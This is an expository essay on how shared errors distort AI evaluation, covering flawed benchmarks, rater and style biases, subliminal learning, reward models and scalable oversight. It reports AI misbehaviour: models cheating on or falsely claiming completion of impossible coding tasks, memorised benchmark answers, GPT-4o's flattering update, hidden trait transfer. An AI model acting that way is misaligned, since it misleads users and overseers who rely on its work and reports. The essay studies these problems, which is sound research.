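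Critics ask how anyone can know that methods are independent. Jacob Stegenga pointed out in 2009 that philosophers had no good general account of what makes two kinds of evidence distinct. Any two methods share something, even if only the same statistics or the same laws of physics. When the right answers are known, researchers can count how often the methods fail together, as Knight and Leveson did with programs, but the result may not apply to other cases.

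The debate over mesosomes shows how difficult this is in practice. From the 1950s, electron microscopists saw these pouches in the membranes of bacteria, and many laboratories confirmed the observation. Biologists later decided that preparing the bacteria for the microscope had produced the pouches. Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that comparing different techniques had not settled the question, because some supported each side. Sylvia Culp replied that the evidence counted against mesosomes once one asked which techniques depended on the same assumptions. Her reply is reasonable, but sorting techniques this way is easier after learning which assumption was wrong.

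Jonah Schupbach proposed a more modest standard in 2018. Two methods can share some features, as long as the second would give a different result if a particular rival explanation of the first method's result were true. For example, a microscopist who suspects that chemicals create the pouches can prepare the bacteria by freezing them instead, even though both images come from an electron microscope. This applies the test from the start of the section to one suspected error at a time, so it does not protect against an error that nobody has thought of.

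### What each method requires

Every method for revealing a shared error needs cases with known answers, an observer with different weaknesses, or a suspicion about where the error lies. The table ranks the methods from least to most demanding.

| Method | Known answers | Different observer | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisingly popular answer | None | A minority who know better | Not needed |
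| Predicting an outcome | Supplied later by events | Not needed | Not needed |
| Different instrument or population | None | Yes | Helps in choosing one without the same weakness |
| Planted cases | Many | Not needed | Helps in choosing cases that would mislead people |
| Negative control | One, that the effect is zero | Not needed | Needed to choose the control |
| Measured error used as a correction | Many | Not needed | Needed to know what the error depends on |

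The less demanding methods usually provide less information. A failed prediction shows that something is wrong but not necessarily what. After their predictions failed in 2020, for example, pollsters still could not identify the cause. Measuring the error takes the most preparation, and it is the only method in the table that yields a correction.

A suspicion is often the easiest of the three to get. Maunder could not send a camera to Mars, but his suspicion about the eye was enough for him and Evans to test the canals 62 years before Mariner 4.

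## How tests of AI inherit the assumptions of the people who write them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. People usually write the tasks and decide which answers are right, and other people check their work. If the checkers miss a mistake, every laboratory that runs the benchmark scores its systems against the same wrong answer. In 2026, auditors of three well-known benchmarks found faults in a large share of the tasks they examined.

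### Errors in a mathematics test

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, some of which would take a specialist days to solve. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted them for the research organisation Epoch AI. When Epoch released the benchmark, it estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) repeated this figure and added that Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%.

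Seven months later, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. After a human review, Epoch released a new version on 12 June 2026. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) called the errors in FrontierMath small but critical. On the corrected problems, all the scores rose and the ranking of the models stayed similar, as one would expect if the errors had lowered every good system's score by roughly the same share. The errors therefore had little effect on comparisons between models, but the original scores understated how much mathematics AI could do.

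In the 2025 article, Epoch pooled all its runs of many models and found that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once. To be cautious, it assumed that 10% of the problems had errors, which left 33% sound but unsolved. If a third of the problems instead had fatal errors, and no model could get credit for those, only about 10% were sound but unsolved, so much of the apparent limit on AI may have come from mistakes in the problems.

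Epoch had also noticed that different companies' models tended to solve the same problems, and inferred that the models had similar skills. Wrong reference answers would add to this pattern, because every competent model fails a problem whose reference answer is wrong.

Models' answers can sometimes help reveal an error in a test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch had misworded one public problem, and that several models had been giving the right answer to the problem as worded, 281,718,171,540. Models may share mistakes too, but they are very unlikely to reach the same twelve-digit number by chance, so a mathematician who saw them agree on it would have good reason to reread the question.

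### Working programs that failed the test

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether AI systems can repair software. Its tasks come from 12 open-source projects. In each task, the system gets a user's report of a fault and must change the program to fix it, without seeing the tests used to check the repair. Those tests come from the change that a human programmer made to fix the same fault.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company worked with 93 software developers to remove unfair tasks from a sample of 1,699. The developers first had to pass a trial on 50 planted cases, which were tasks that OpenAI's engineers had already labelled. Three developers then judged each task separately, and OpenAI discarded the task if any of them found a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the sample. OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining tasks and called them SWE-bench Verified.

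By early 2026 the best systems passed about 81% of these 500 tasks, and progress had slowed. OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of the 138 had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible for any model or person to solve.

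In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that were missing from the report. One task was to make a diagram tool read the type labels in a program. The tests required a function called `get_annotation`, so a working repair that used another name would fail. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the report. One report described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three faults.

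About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. A system that solved all the others but none of these would score about 84%, only slightly above the record at the time.

Some systems passed flawed tasks because their training data contained the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one, it used a setting memorised from a project's release notes, which the tests required but the report did not mention. All the leading models that OpenAI checked could reproduce the official repair or the exact wording of some tasks. The score therefore combined two opposite errors, because faulty tests lowered it and memorised answers raised it.

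OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later in the year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents that could run the code investigated these further, and a researcher reviewed their findings and judged 200 tasks (27.4%) to be broken. Human engineers, working five to a task, identified 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate was about 30%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong forum post about a separate audit of the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

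### Why the checkers missed the faults

The developers who checked SWE-bench Verified could have missed this many faults without having any blind spot in common. Suppose that a share *f* of the original tasks had faults, that each of the three reviewers caught a fault with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that nobody flagged a sound task. Reviewers discarded 68.3% of the tasks, and at least 16% of those they kept were faulty, so

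f[1 − (1 − p)³] = 0.683 and f(1 − p)³ = 0.16 × 0.317

Adding the two equations gives *f* = 0.73, and *p* is then about 0.59, a believable share of faults for a developer to catch when checking unfamiliar code. But the totals would be much the same if each reviewer caught 90% of ordinary faults and about 5% of the tasks had a fault that none of them would recognise.

The faults in FrontierMath look like ordinary slips in long and difficult work, but most of those in the coding benchmarks have a common cause. Programmers had written the tests to check one particular repair, and the benchmark builders used them to judge any repair. SWE-bench Pro took its tasks from project histories, as SWE-bench had, and had the same weakness. This is a shared assumption, although OpenAI had already warned about it in 2024 and told its reviewers to look for it. The reviewers may have missed some cases because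 a function's name seems obvious to anyone who already knows it, but that is a guess.

Engineers recognised the faults after failed attempts by strong models drew attention to them. This makes the faults unlike ultraviolet colours in feathers, which people cannot see even when someone points to them.

The auditors were more likely to find tests that reject good work than tests that accept bad work, because somebody may investigate when strong models fail but has no reason to look when a model passes. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, engineers chose tests that checked too little as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agent-based review. But the engineers examined only the 286 tasks that the filter had flagged, so the other 445 may contain more such tests. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to look for marks that its models unfairly lost, although it reported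 the memorised answers that had helped its own scores.

### Whether a reasoning test measures reasoning

A benchmark whose items are all correct can still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures the abstract ability it is meant to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) assessed the construct validity of 445 AI benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. They started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences, filtered them using keywords and an AI model, and assigned the remaining papers to 29 experts.

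For each benchmark, the experts recorded what it was meant to measure, which task it used and how it was scored. GSM8K, a popular mathematics benchmark, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. It uses word problems of the kind that children solve at school, and gives a mark if the final answer matches exactly. Someone could accept every answer in GSM8K as correct and still doubt that it measures reasoning in general, since solving the problems also takes reading and arithmetic.

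| What the benchmark's authors did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Scored at least some answers by exact match | 81% |
| Defined what they wanted to measure | 78% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53% |
| Compared the benchmark with others for similar abilities | 35% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

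Almost half of the definitions concerned concepts that people define differently, such as harmlessness. If two teams define harmlessness differently, a model may do well on one team's benchmark and badly on the other's even though neither team has made a mistake. The benchmarks will agree if every team adopts the same narrow definition, but then nobody will notice what they all leave out.

Researchers who reuse a human exam to test AI systems inherit decisions that its writers made for human candidates. AIME, an American mathematics competition, does not allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. Bean and colleagues point out that success on such questions does not predict success with larger numbers, on which language models do worse. Examiners also seldom ask the same question again in different words. They can usually assume that a student who understands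 it would answer both versions correctly, but a language model may change its answer when someone rephrases the question.

The percentages in the review are approximate, because one main reviewer assessed most of the papers. Forty-six papers had two reviewers, whose agreement averaged 0.524 on a version of kappa that treats every available answer as equally likely by chance. For a yes-or-no question, that means agreeing on 76% of the papers. All 29 reviewers came from machine learning or language processing, so any professional assumption they shared about what makes a good test would have affected the review too.

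Researchers can check what benchmarks measure by comparing them with one another. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two criteria that psychologists have used since the 1950s. Scores on different tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should be less closely related to scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity).

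Agreement between tests of the same ability, known as convergent validity, cannot by itself rule out a shared error. Suppose that a model's score on a mathematics benchmark is the sum of its mathematical ability, its skill at reading the questions, and chance, and that all three vary independently and by the same amount from model to model. Two such benchmarks will have a correlation of 0.67, but half of the variance they share will come from reading skill. A history benchmark that depends on reading to the same degree will have a correlation of 0.33 with each of them. If the mathematics scores did not depend on reading, that correlation would be zero. Real models are harder to analyse because those that are better at mathematics tend to be better at history and reading too.

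### Treating a machine as if it were a person

Researchers who study language models have borrowed many of their methods from experimental psychology, which developed them for people. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that this can lead researchers to credit a model with a human ability because its answers look human. It can also lead them to deny that a model has an ability because it fails a test for reasons that would not apply to a person, or because it succeeds by a method that no person would use.

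Overestimating a model's ability is a well-known mistake with coding benchmarks. A programmer who fixes 400 bugs in unfamiliar software must be good at fixing bugs, because nobody could have memorised all the fixes, but a language model might have memorised many of them.

Millière and Rathkopf illustrate the opposite mistake with Hu and Frank's work on whether language models know grammar. A tester can show a model the sentences "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which is better English, or compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. The second method often gives better results. A model may assign higher probabilities to grammatical sentences without being able to answer questions about them, so testers who only ask the question will underestimate its knowledge of grammar.

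Test conditions can disadvantage a model, as they disadvantaged the apes that psychologists compared with children. Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than language models at matching subjects to verbs in sentences with several nested clauses. But only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen repeated the test with a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen.

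Results from letter puzzles are harder to interpret. If ABC becomes ABE, then MNO should become MNQ, because the last letter moves two places. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or surpassed the average person on such puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell then reordered the alphabet, and the models did worse, which they took as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which the models of the time did badly. People have to keep track of positions too, but they can look back at the alphabet on the page.

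A defender of AI could explain away almost any failure in this way, just as researchers could explain why an elephant ignored a mark on its head after responding to it once. Such an explanation is useful only if someone can test it. If a model does worse with the scrambled alphabet because it has trouble counting, then letting it run a short program to count should make it do about as well as with the ordinary alphabet. If it still does much worse, counting was not the main problem.

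The amount of computing that testers allow can also matter. Geiping and colleagues built a model that can process a question repeatedly before answering. In one question, someone made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, and had to get larger jars because something was too big. The model had to identify what was too big. It favoured "jars" after a few rounds of processing, but switched to the right answer, "glow sticks", after more rounds. Testers who had stopped it early would have concluded that it could not understand the sentence.

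When a model succeeds by an unfamiliar method, Millière and Rathkopf think researchers should ask how generally the method works. A model that has memorised a table of sums cannot add, because it will fail on any sum outside the table, but one that has learned a general procedure can, even if no person adds that way. Researchers can check by trying new sums or by looking inside the model for the procedure. Looking inside can mislead them, because a pattern that resembles a human method may contribute little to the answers.

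### How scoring rules change the result

Even when people agree on the tasks, they have to decide what counts as solving them. In Epoch's 2025 experiments, GPT-5 solved 29% of the FrontierMath problems in a single run, and 46% at least once in 32 runs. The second figure is higher because a model that has a probability *p* of solving a problem in one run will solve it at least once in *N* runs with probability

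1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

A model with a 2% chance of answering correctly on each run has a 48% chance of at least one correct answer in 32 independent runs. The single-run figure is more useful to someone who needs a correct answer today. Epoch was more interested in what later models might do reliably, so it looked at what the models could do at all.

A test's result can depend heavily on how evaluators count cheating, where a model passes a task without doing the work as intended. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. It measures length by how long a skilled person would take, so its scale assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. In June 2026 METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. Counting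 cheating as failure gives a shorter horizon than counting it as success. METR did not consider the figures robust.

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on its benchmark ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. The score depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. ARC Prize treats the lower score as the fair basis for comparing models, but the higher score is more relevant to someone who wants to know what the model can do with OpenAI's tools.

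If every laboratory adopted the same harness, their scores might agree closely, and the difference of 37 points would disappear from view.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In the examples so far, people could recognise the problem once they knew where to look. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect, which they called subliminal learning, that people could not have found by reading the data.

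*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers instructed a language model, the teacher, to have some trait, such as an obsession with cats. They had the teacher continue lists of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982", and discarded any output that wasn't in the required form. They then trained a second model, the student, on the remaining numbers. The paper reports that the student sometimes acquired the teacher's trait. For example, it might answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked for its favourite animal.

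In one of Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the teacher model favoured owls. The student model named owls as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training on the teacher's numbers and more than 60% afterwards. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without this preference did not change in this way, so training on numbers alone was not the cause. In another experiment, the teacher had learned harmful behaviour from badly written code. Even after the researchers removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, the student gave harmful answers to almost 10% of a set of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for a control student.

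Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason to expect some transfer when the teacher and student start as copies of the same model. A model's behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called weights. Let *d* be the small change in weights that gives the teacher its trait, and let *J* be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into the resulting change in outputs on the training data. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jd*. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by ηJᵀJd, where η is a small positive number. Multiplying this change by *d* shows whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction:

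d · (ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|²

The result cannot be negative, whatever the training data are about, so a student that imitates the teacher's numbers either moves towards the teacher or stays the same distance from it. The calculation covers only one small step and does not predict whether the trait will become strong enough to notice.

If the two models start from different weights, the calculation no longer applies. In the experiments, traits generally did not pass between models of different origins, which suggests that the numbers contained no coded message about owls that a careful reader could learn to decipher. Cloud and colleagues also asked language models to find the traits in the data, and the models could not do so reliably. AI systems that only read the data therefore share this limitation with people, and a large panel of either would have approved the data.

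To find the trait, researchers have to train a student model and test its behaviour against a control student's. They also have to think of the right question, because someone who asked only about animals would not have discovered the harmful answers.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also reported it in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model whose weights are public. Schrodi and colleagues found it in another small model, Gemma-3-4B, but reported that rewording the instructions usually suppressed it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that uses fewer computing resources because it leaves a model's original weights unchanged and adjusts a small set of added ones. If this is right, the risk depends heavily on how a company trains its models. The explanation is hard to check for the GPT models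 because OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works.

### Whether people need new words for AI

If AI systems can learn things from data that people cannot see there, human words may not describe everything the systems have learned. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) makes this argument, starting from the premise that people and machines have different concepts. A researcher who uses only existing words will therefore describe a machine's concept by the nearest human one and may not notice the difference. The paper proposes inventing new words, both for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want to convey precisely to machines.

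As a demonstration, researchers added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent those words. One word made the model give answers of a desired length, and another made its answers more varied.

The demonstration supports only part of the argument. People already had the ideas of length and variety, so it shows that a new word can convey a human concept to a machine, but not that people can learn a concept that only machines have. They would need to do that to notice something every human tester had missed. New words can also create a false sense of understanding. Someone who invents a word for a pattern inside a model still has to show that the pattern exists and affects what the model does. Bean and colleagues found that many researchers had not done the equivalent for familiar words such as "reasoning".

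There are also good reasons to keep human terms. People who want to know whether a system gives safe medical advice are asking about harm to patients, and they would still need an answer in those terms even if the system turned out to sort illnesses in an entirely different way. Human abilities are also the only examples of thinking in language that researchers know well. Millière and Rathkopf accept that studies of AI have to start from human abilities, but propose using them to guide the search, not as a condition that a machine must meet.

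Researchers can revise their terms as they learn more, much as biologists stopped classifying animals by appearance. The dispute over letter puzzles began with one term, "analogical reasoning", and led researchers to ask whether seeing a pattern and counting positions are separate abilities in a machine. Bean and colleagues similarly recommend measuring separately how much GSM8K depends on reading and how much on logic. Researchers can test both distinctions without first inventing a new vocabulary.

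## What goes wrong when people judge AI answers and systems are trained on the verdicts

Companies often compare AI systems by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Suppose that answer A is slightly worse than answer B but longer, and that readers favour longer answers without realising it. Analysts usually describe such votes with the Bradley–Terry model, which adds up influences on a scale of log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that a reader will choose A. Say that A's lower quality contributes −0.2 and its extra length contributes +0.5. Then

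log-odds of choosing A = −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3

share who choose A = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3)) = 57.4%

If the answers had been equally long, only 45% would have chosen A.

With 100 votes, the 95% interval for A's share runs from about 48% to 67%, so an analyst could not rule out that most readers prefer B. With 10,000 votes, it runs from about 56% to 58%, and the wrong winner looks certain. The votes on this pair show only the total of 0.3. An answer that was better by 0.3 and no longer than its rival would get the same votes, so an analyst could not distinguish the two cases by counting more of them.

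### Correcting a leaderboard for style

Chatbot Arena ranks AI systems by votes of this kind. Visitors to the website compare answers from two systems without knowing which systems wrote them, and pick the better one. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tried to separate what the systems wrote from how they wrote it by adding style to the model:

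log-odds = strength of first system − strength of second system + γ × (difference in length / total length)

If the first answer has 600 words and the second has 200, the fraction is 0.5, and a γ of 1 would add the 0.5 in the example above. Analysts cannot estimate γ from one pair of answers, but the same system writes relatively long answers to some questions and relatively short ones to others, so they can estimate how much more often it wins when its answer is longer. Li and colleagues also counted headings, bold phrases and lists.

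Length had the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading systems at the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. The site now shows the corrected ranking by default, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*.

The correction may take away credit that a system deserves. An answer that works through a problem step by step is longer, and may also be more likely to be right. Li and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis couldn't separate these effects, and hoped to run randomised trials that would.

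It also covers only features that somebody has thought to measure. The first version left out tone and emoji. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) added them the following year, using an AI model to classify the tone of each answer. In the results published by Arena, as the site is now called, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to make fun of them. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a similar leaderboard that also corrects for loading time, which isn't part of the answer.

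Developers can tailor a model to whatever voters like. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on the voting site. The site's operators later said that Meta had customised this version to optimise for human preference and should have made that clearer (statement reprinted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, 2025). This version was one of the models that dropped in the rankings when Chen and colleagues corrected for tone and emoji.

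### Factual errors that readers let pass

In *Style Over Substance* (2025), Wu and Aji tested which flaws judges penalize by having crowd workers, experts and language models compare machine-written answers that contained deliberate faults. The judges rated answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or ungrammatical.

The judges may have noticed the false statements but minded them less than bad grammar, or they may have missed them. Wu and Aji proposed scoring accuracy and other qualities separately instead of asking for one overall verdict. This significantly improved the language models' evaluations, especially of accuracy, but not the crowd workers'. Separate scores should have helped if the crowd workers had seen the errors and given them too little weight, so they probably missed many of the errors. A style correction can't fix this, because an analyst can count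 headings automatically but has to check facts to find the answers with false statements.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that caused it to flatter users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

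In a passage that Willison quotes, OpenAI explained that the update included a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article about the episode, says this signal weakened the influence of other training signals. Before the release, some of the company's testers said the model seemed slightly "off". OpenAI released it anyway because users had liked the new version in A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others the old one.

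The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and the A/B tests had the same weakness. They measured whether people liked the answers soon after reading them, not whether the answers were good for them. If flattery makes people like an answer more, both will favour flattering answers. OpenAI said in its first statement, reprinted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

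The episode does not show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes may have caused the problem together, though each had looked beneficial when tested alone.

### What statistics about raters can correct

Raters, the people who score AI answers, can also distort results by differing from one another. A system may look bad because a harsh rater happened to score it. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, adjust for this with a model that psychologists developed for marking exams:

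log-odds of score k rather than k − 1 = θ − δ − ρ − τ

Here θ is the quality of the answer, δ is how hard it is to score well on a particular criterion, ρ is the rater's severity, and τ reflects how readily that rater uses each score.

They applied it to an OpenAI dataset in which 15 raters had scored summaries of news articles on seven-point scales for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. People had written some of the summaries, and AI systems had written most of the others. One rater was severe and kept to the middle of the scale. A model called T5 ranked best among the AI systems by simple averages. After the adjustment, two systems trained on human feedback overtook both T5 and the human writers.

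Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call this a proof of concept. They fitted the model to each system separately because they could not estimate a joint version. The adjusted scores may therefore not all be on quite the same scale.

The adjustment cannot remove a lean that all the raters share. If one adds the same amount *c* to every rater's severity and to the quality of every answer, then

(θ + c) − (ρ + c) = θ − ρ

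and the model predicts exactly the same scores. Fifteen raters who are all too lenient therefore look the same as fifteen fair raters with better summaries to read, and the model can estimate severity only relative to the other raters. The model would also count a shared fondness for long summaries as part of θ, which could change the ranking of the systems.

*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes simulations at Google that tested how many raters an evaluation needs. The simulations were based on judgments of toxic comments, unsafe chatbot conversations and similar material, and varied the number of items from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500. The usual one to five raters per item were often too few, and reliable results often took more than ten. Adding items was generally the better use of the budget for comparing a system with the majority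 opinion, while adding raters was better for capturing the range of opinions. With the right balance of items and raters, about 1,000 ratings in total could be enough.

Korn and Welty wanted results that other researchers could reproduce. For a question with no single right answer, such as how offensive people find a joke, adding raters shows more accurately what people think. But when raters share an error, adding raters makes the error easier to reproduce. In the vote at the start of this section, a single reader picks the longer, worse answer 57% of the time, and a majority of 101 readers picks it 93% of the time.

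Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, allow in principle for errors that raters share. They divide the error in a label into parts that come from the item, the rater and the occasion, such as a moment of tiredness. In one illustration, two raters make the same mistake about an ambiguous claim. They fitted this model to 500 pairs of sentences for which four people had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first. The item mattered more than the rater or the occasion.

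To fit the model, though, Chew and colleagues needed a right answer for each item, so they used the consensus and counted any label that differed from it as an error. If all four people had given the same wrong answer, all four labels would have counted as correct. In a second version, the raters reviewed their own labels and explanations two months later, and a label counted as an error if the rater who gave it now rejected it. This catches slips that raters can recognise on a second look, but not misunderstandings they still have two months later.

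### Learning to predict the raters

Developers also use people's verdicts to train AI systems. In a common method, they collect votes on pairs of answers and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those votes. They then train the system to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

A reward model trained on the votes between A and B will do best if it scores A 0.3 higher than B. A model that measured only quality would score A 0.2 lower than B and predict that 45% of readers would choose A. After 100 votes, the data would typically favour the model that includes the effect of length by about 22 to 1, and after 10,000 votes by about 10¹³⁴ to 1. Collecting more votes makes training less likely to produce the model that measures only quality.

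A small number of biased examples may be enough to create such a preference. *From Lists to Emojis* (2025) found that people, GPT-4 and top-ranking reward models all had strong preferences for formats such as lists, links, bold text and emoji. Biased examples making up less than 1% of the data were enough to introduce a significant bias.

The same thing can happen with questions that have right answers. Suppose raters mislabel 5% of the training questions. One system always reports the truth, and another gives its best prediction of what the raters would say.

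| | Raters' mistakes are random | Raters all make the same predictable mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Labels matched by reporting the truth | 95% | 95% |
| Labels matched by predicting the raters | 95% | 100% |

Nobody can predict random mistakes, so the best guess about a rater's label is the true answer, and a system that predicts labels behaves like one that gives true answers. But if the mistakes follow a pattern, a system can learn the pattern, and training rewards it for doing so.

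A careful developer might train the system only on questions that people are sure to answer correctly. A system that reports the truth and one that predicts human answers would then both match every label, so the labels would give no reason to prefer the truthful one. They would differ only later, on questions that people get wrong. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), using the example of an AI system guarding a diamond that people can see only through a camera. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, a system that reports what it knows will say that the diamond is gone, while one that predicts human answers will say that it is safe.

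Training labels only partly determine what a system learns, because some patterns are easier to learn than others. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2023 by training strong models on labels from weaker ones. The strong models made fewer mistakes than the weaker ones, so they had not simply copied the labels. But they did learn to repeat some of the weaker models' errors. People's errors may be easier or harder to learn than a weak model's, so these results are only a rough guide to training on human labels.

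### Mistakes that survive review

Training on verdicts can also change which mistakes a system makes. Suppose a system makes 80 obvious mistakes, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 20 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. If each round of training removes the mistakes reviewers caught and adds no new ones, 8 obvious mistakes and 18 subtle ones remain after the first round.

| | Obvious mistakes | Subtle mistakes | Share that reviewers would catch |
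|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 74% |
| After one round | 8 | 18 | 35% |
| After two rounds | 1 | 16 | 14% |

The system has improved from 100 mistakes to 17, but reviewers would find only two or three of the 17. If they still believed that they catch three quarters of all mistakes, they would conclude that there were about three in total. More reviewers would help only if they noticed subtle mistakes that the others missed.

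*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to a plan that some AI researchers favour, in which AI agents would do more and more of the research on making later AI systems safe and people would review the results. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at Britain's AI Security Institute, argue that mistakes in this research would tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch, even if no agent were trying to deceive anyone. They think further training could also make the mistakes harder to spot, an effect the table does not include.

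They add that agents may make mistakes no person would make, so reviewers would not think to look for them. For instance, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py` and so reveal to the AI system being tested that researchers are checking whether it schemes. Agents that are copies of one model will also tend to make the same mistakes. If ten papers by such agents all supported the safety of a new system but depended on the same false assumption, they would provide little more evidence than one paper.

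Bowkis and colleagues did not test the claim that mistakes become concentrated where reviewers miss them. They cite company reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of cases. These figures are evidence that current systems produce misleading work, but not that the remaining mistakes are harder to catch, because the companies caught this misconduct. Bowkis and colleagues also say that many current errors are relatively easy to find.

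An earlier experiment, published by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues in 2024, comes closer to a test. They reported that training language models on human feedback made the models' answers to reading questions and programming tasks more convincing but not more correct, and that people working under time limits then accepted more wrong answers. This supports the general argument, but for short tasks rather than research. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them. This would show which errors escape review. To find out whether training makes such errors more common, researchers would also have to compare agents before and after training.

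### Checking an answer after seeing it

Researchers on scalable oversight look for ways to help people supervise AI work they could not check on their own. In an encouraging early result from 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who discussed difficult questions with a language model answered more of them correctly than either people or the model did alone.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the transcripts. On a test of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. People did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's.

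This strategy can beat both the person and the model without anyone catching a mistake. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-choice questions and guesses the rest, scoring 55%. The model gets 70% right, whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they score 40% + 0.6 × 70%, or 82%. On the questions the person could not answer, the person accepts all of the model's errors. On a harder test where the person knows none of the answers, the pair would do no better than the model.

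The transcripts do not prove that people used this strategy, since easy questions may also need less discussion. Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern in a second test about long stories that participants had no time to read in full. They note that the strategy would have been useless there, because hardly anyone could have known the answers.

They then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people used GPT-3.5 to help them with hard two-choice questions. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who consulted it were right significantly less often, 69% of the time. Those who also read the model's arguments for each of the two choices were right 73% of the time, not significantly different from the model alone.

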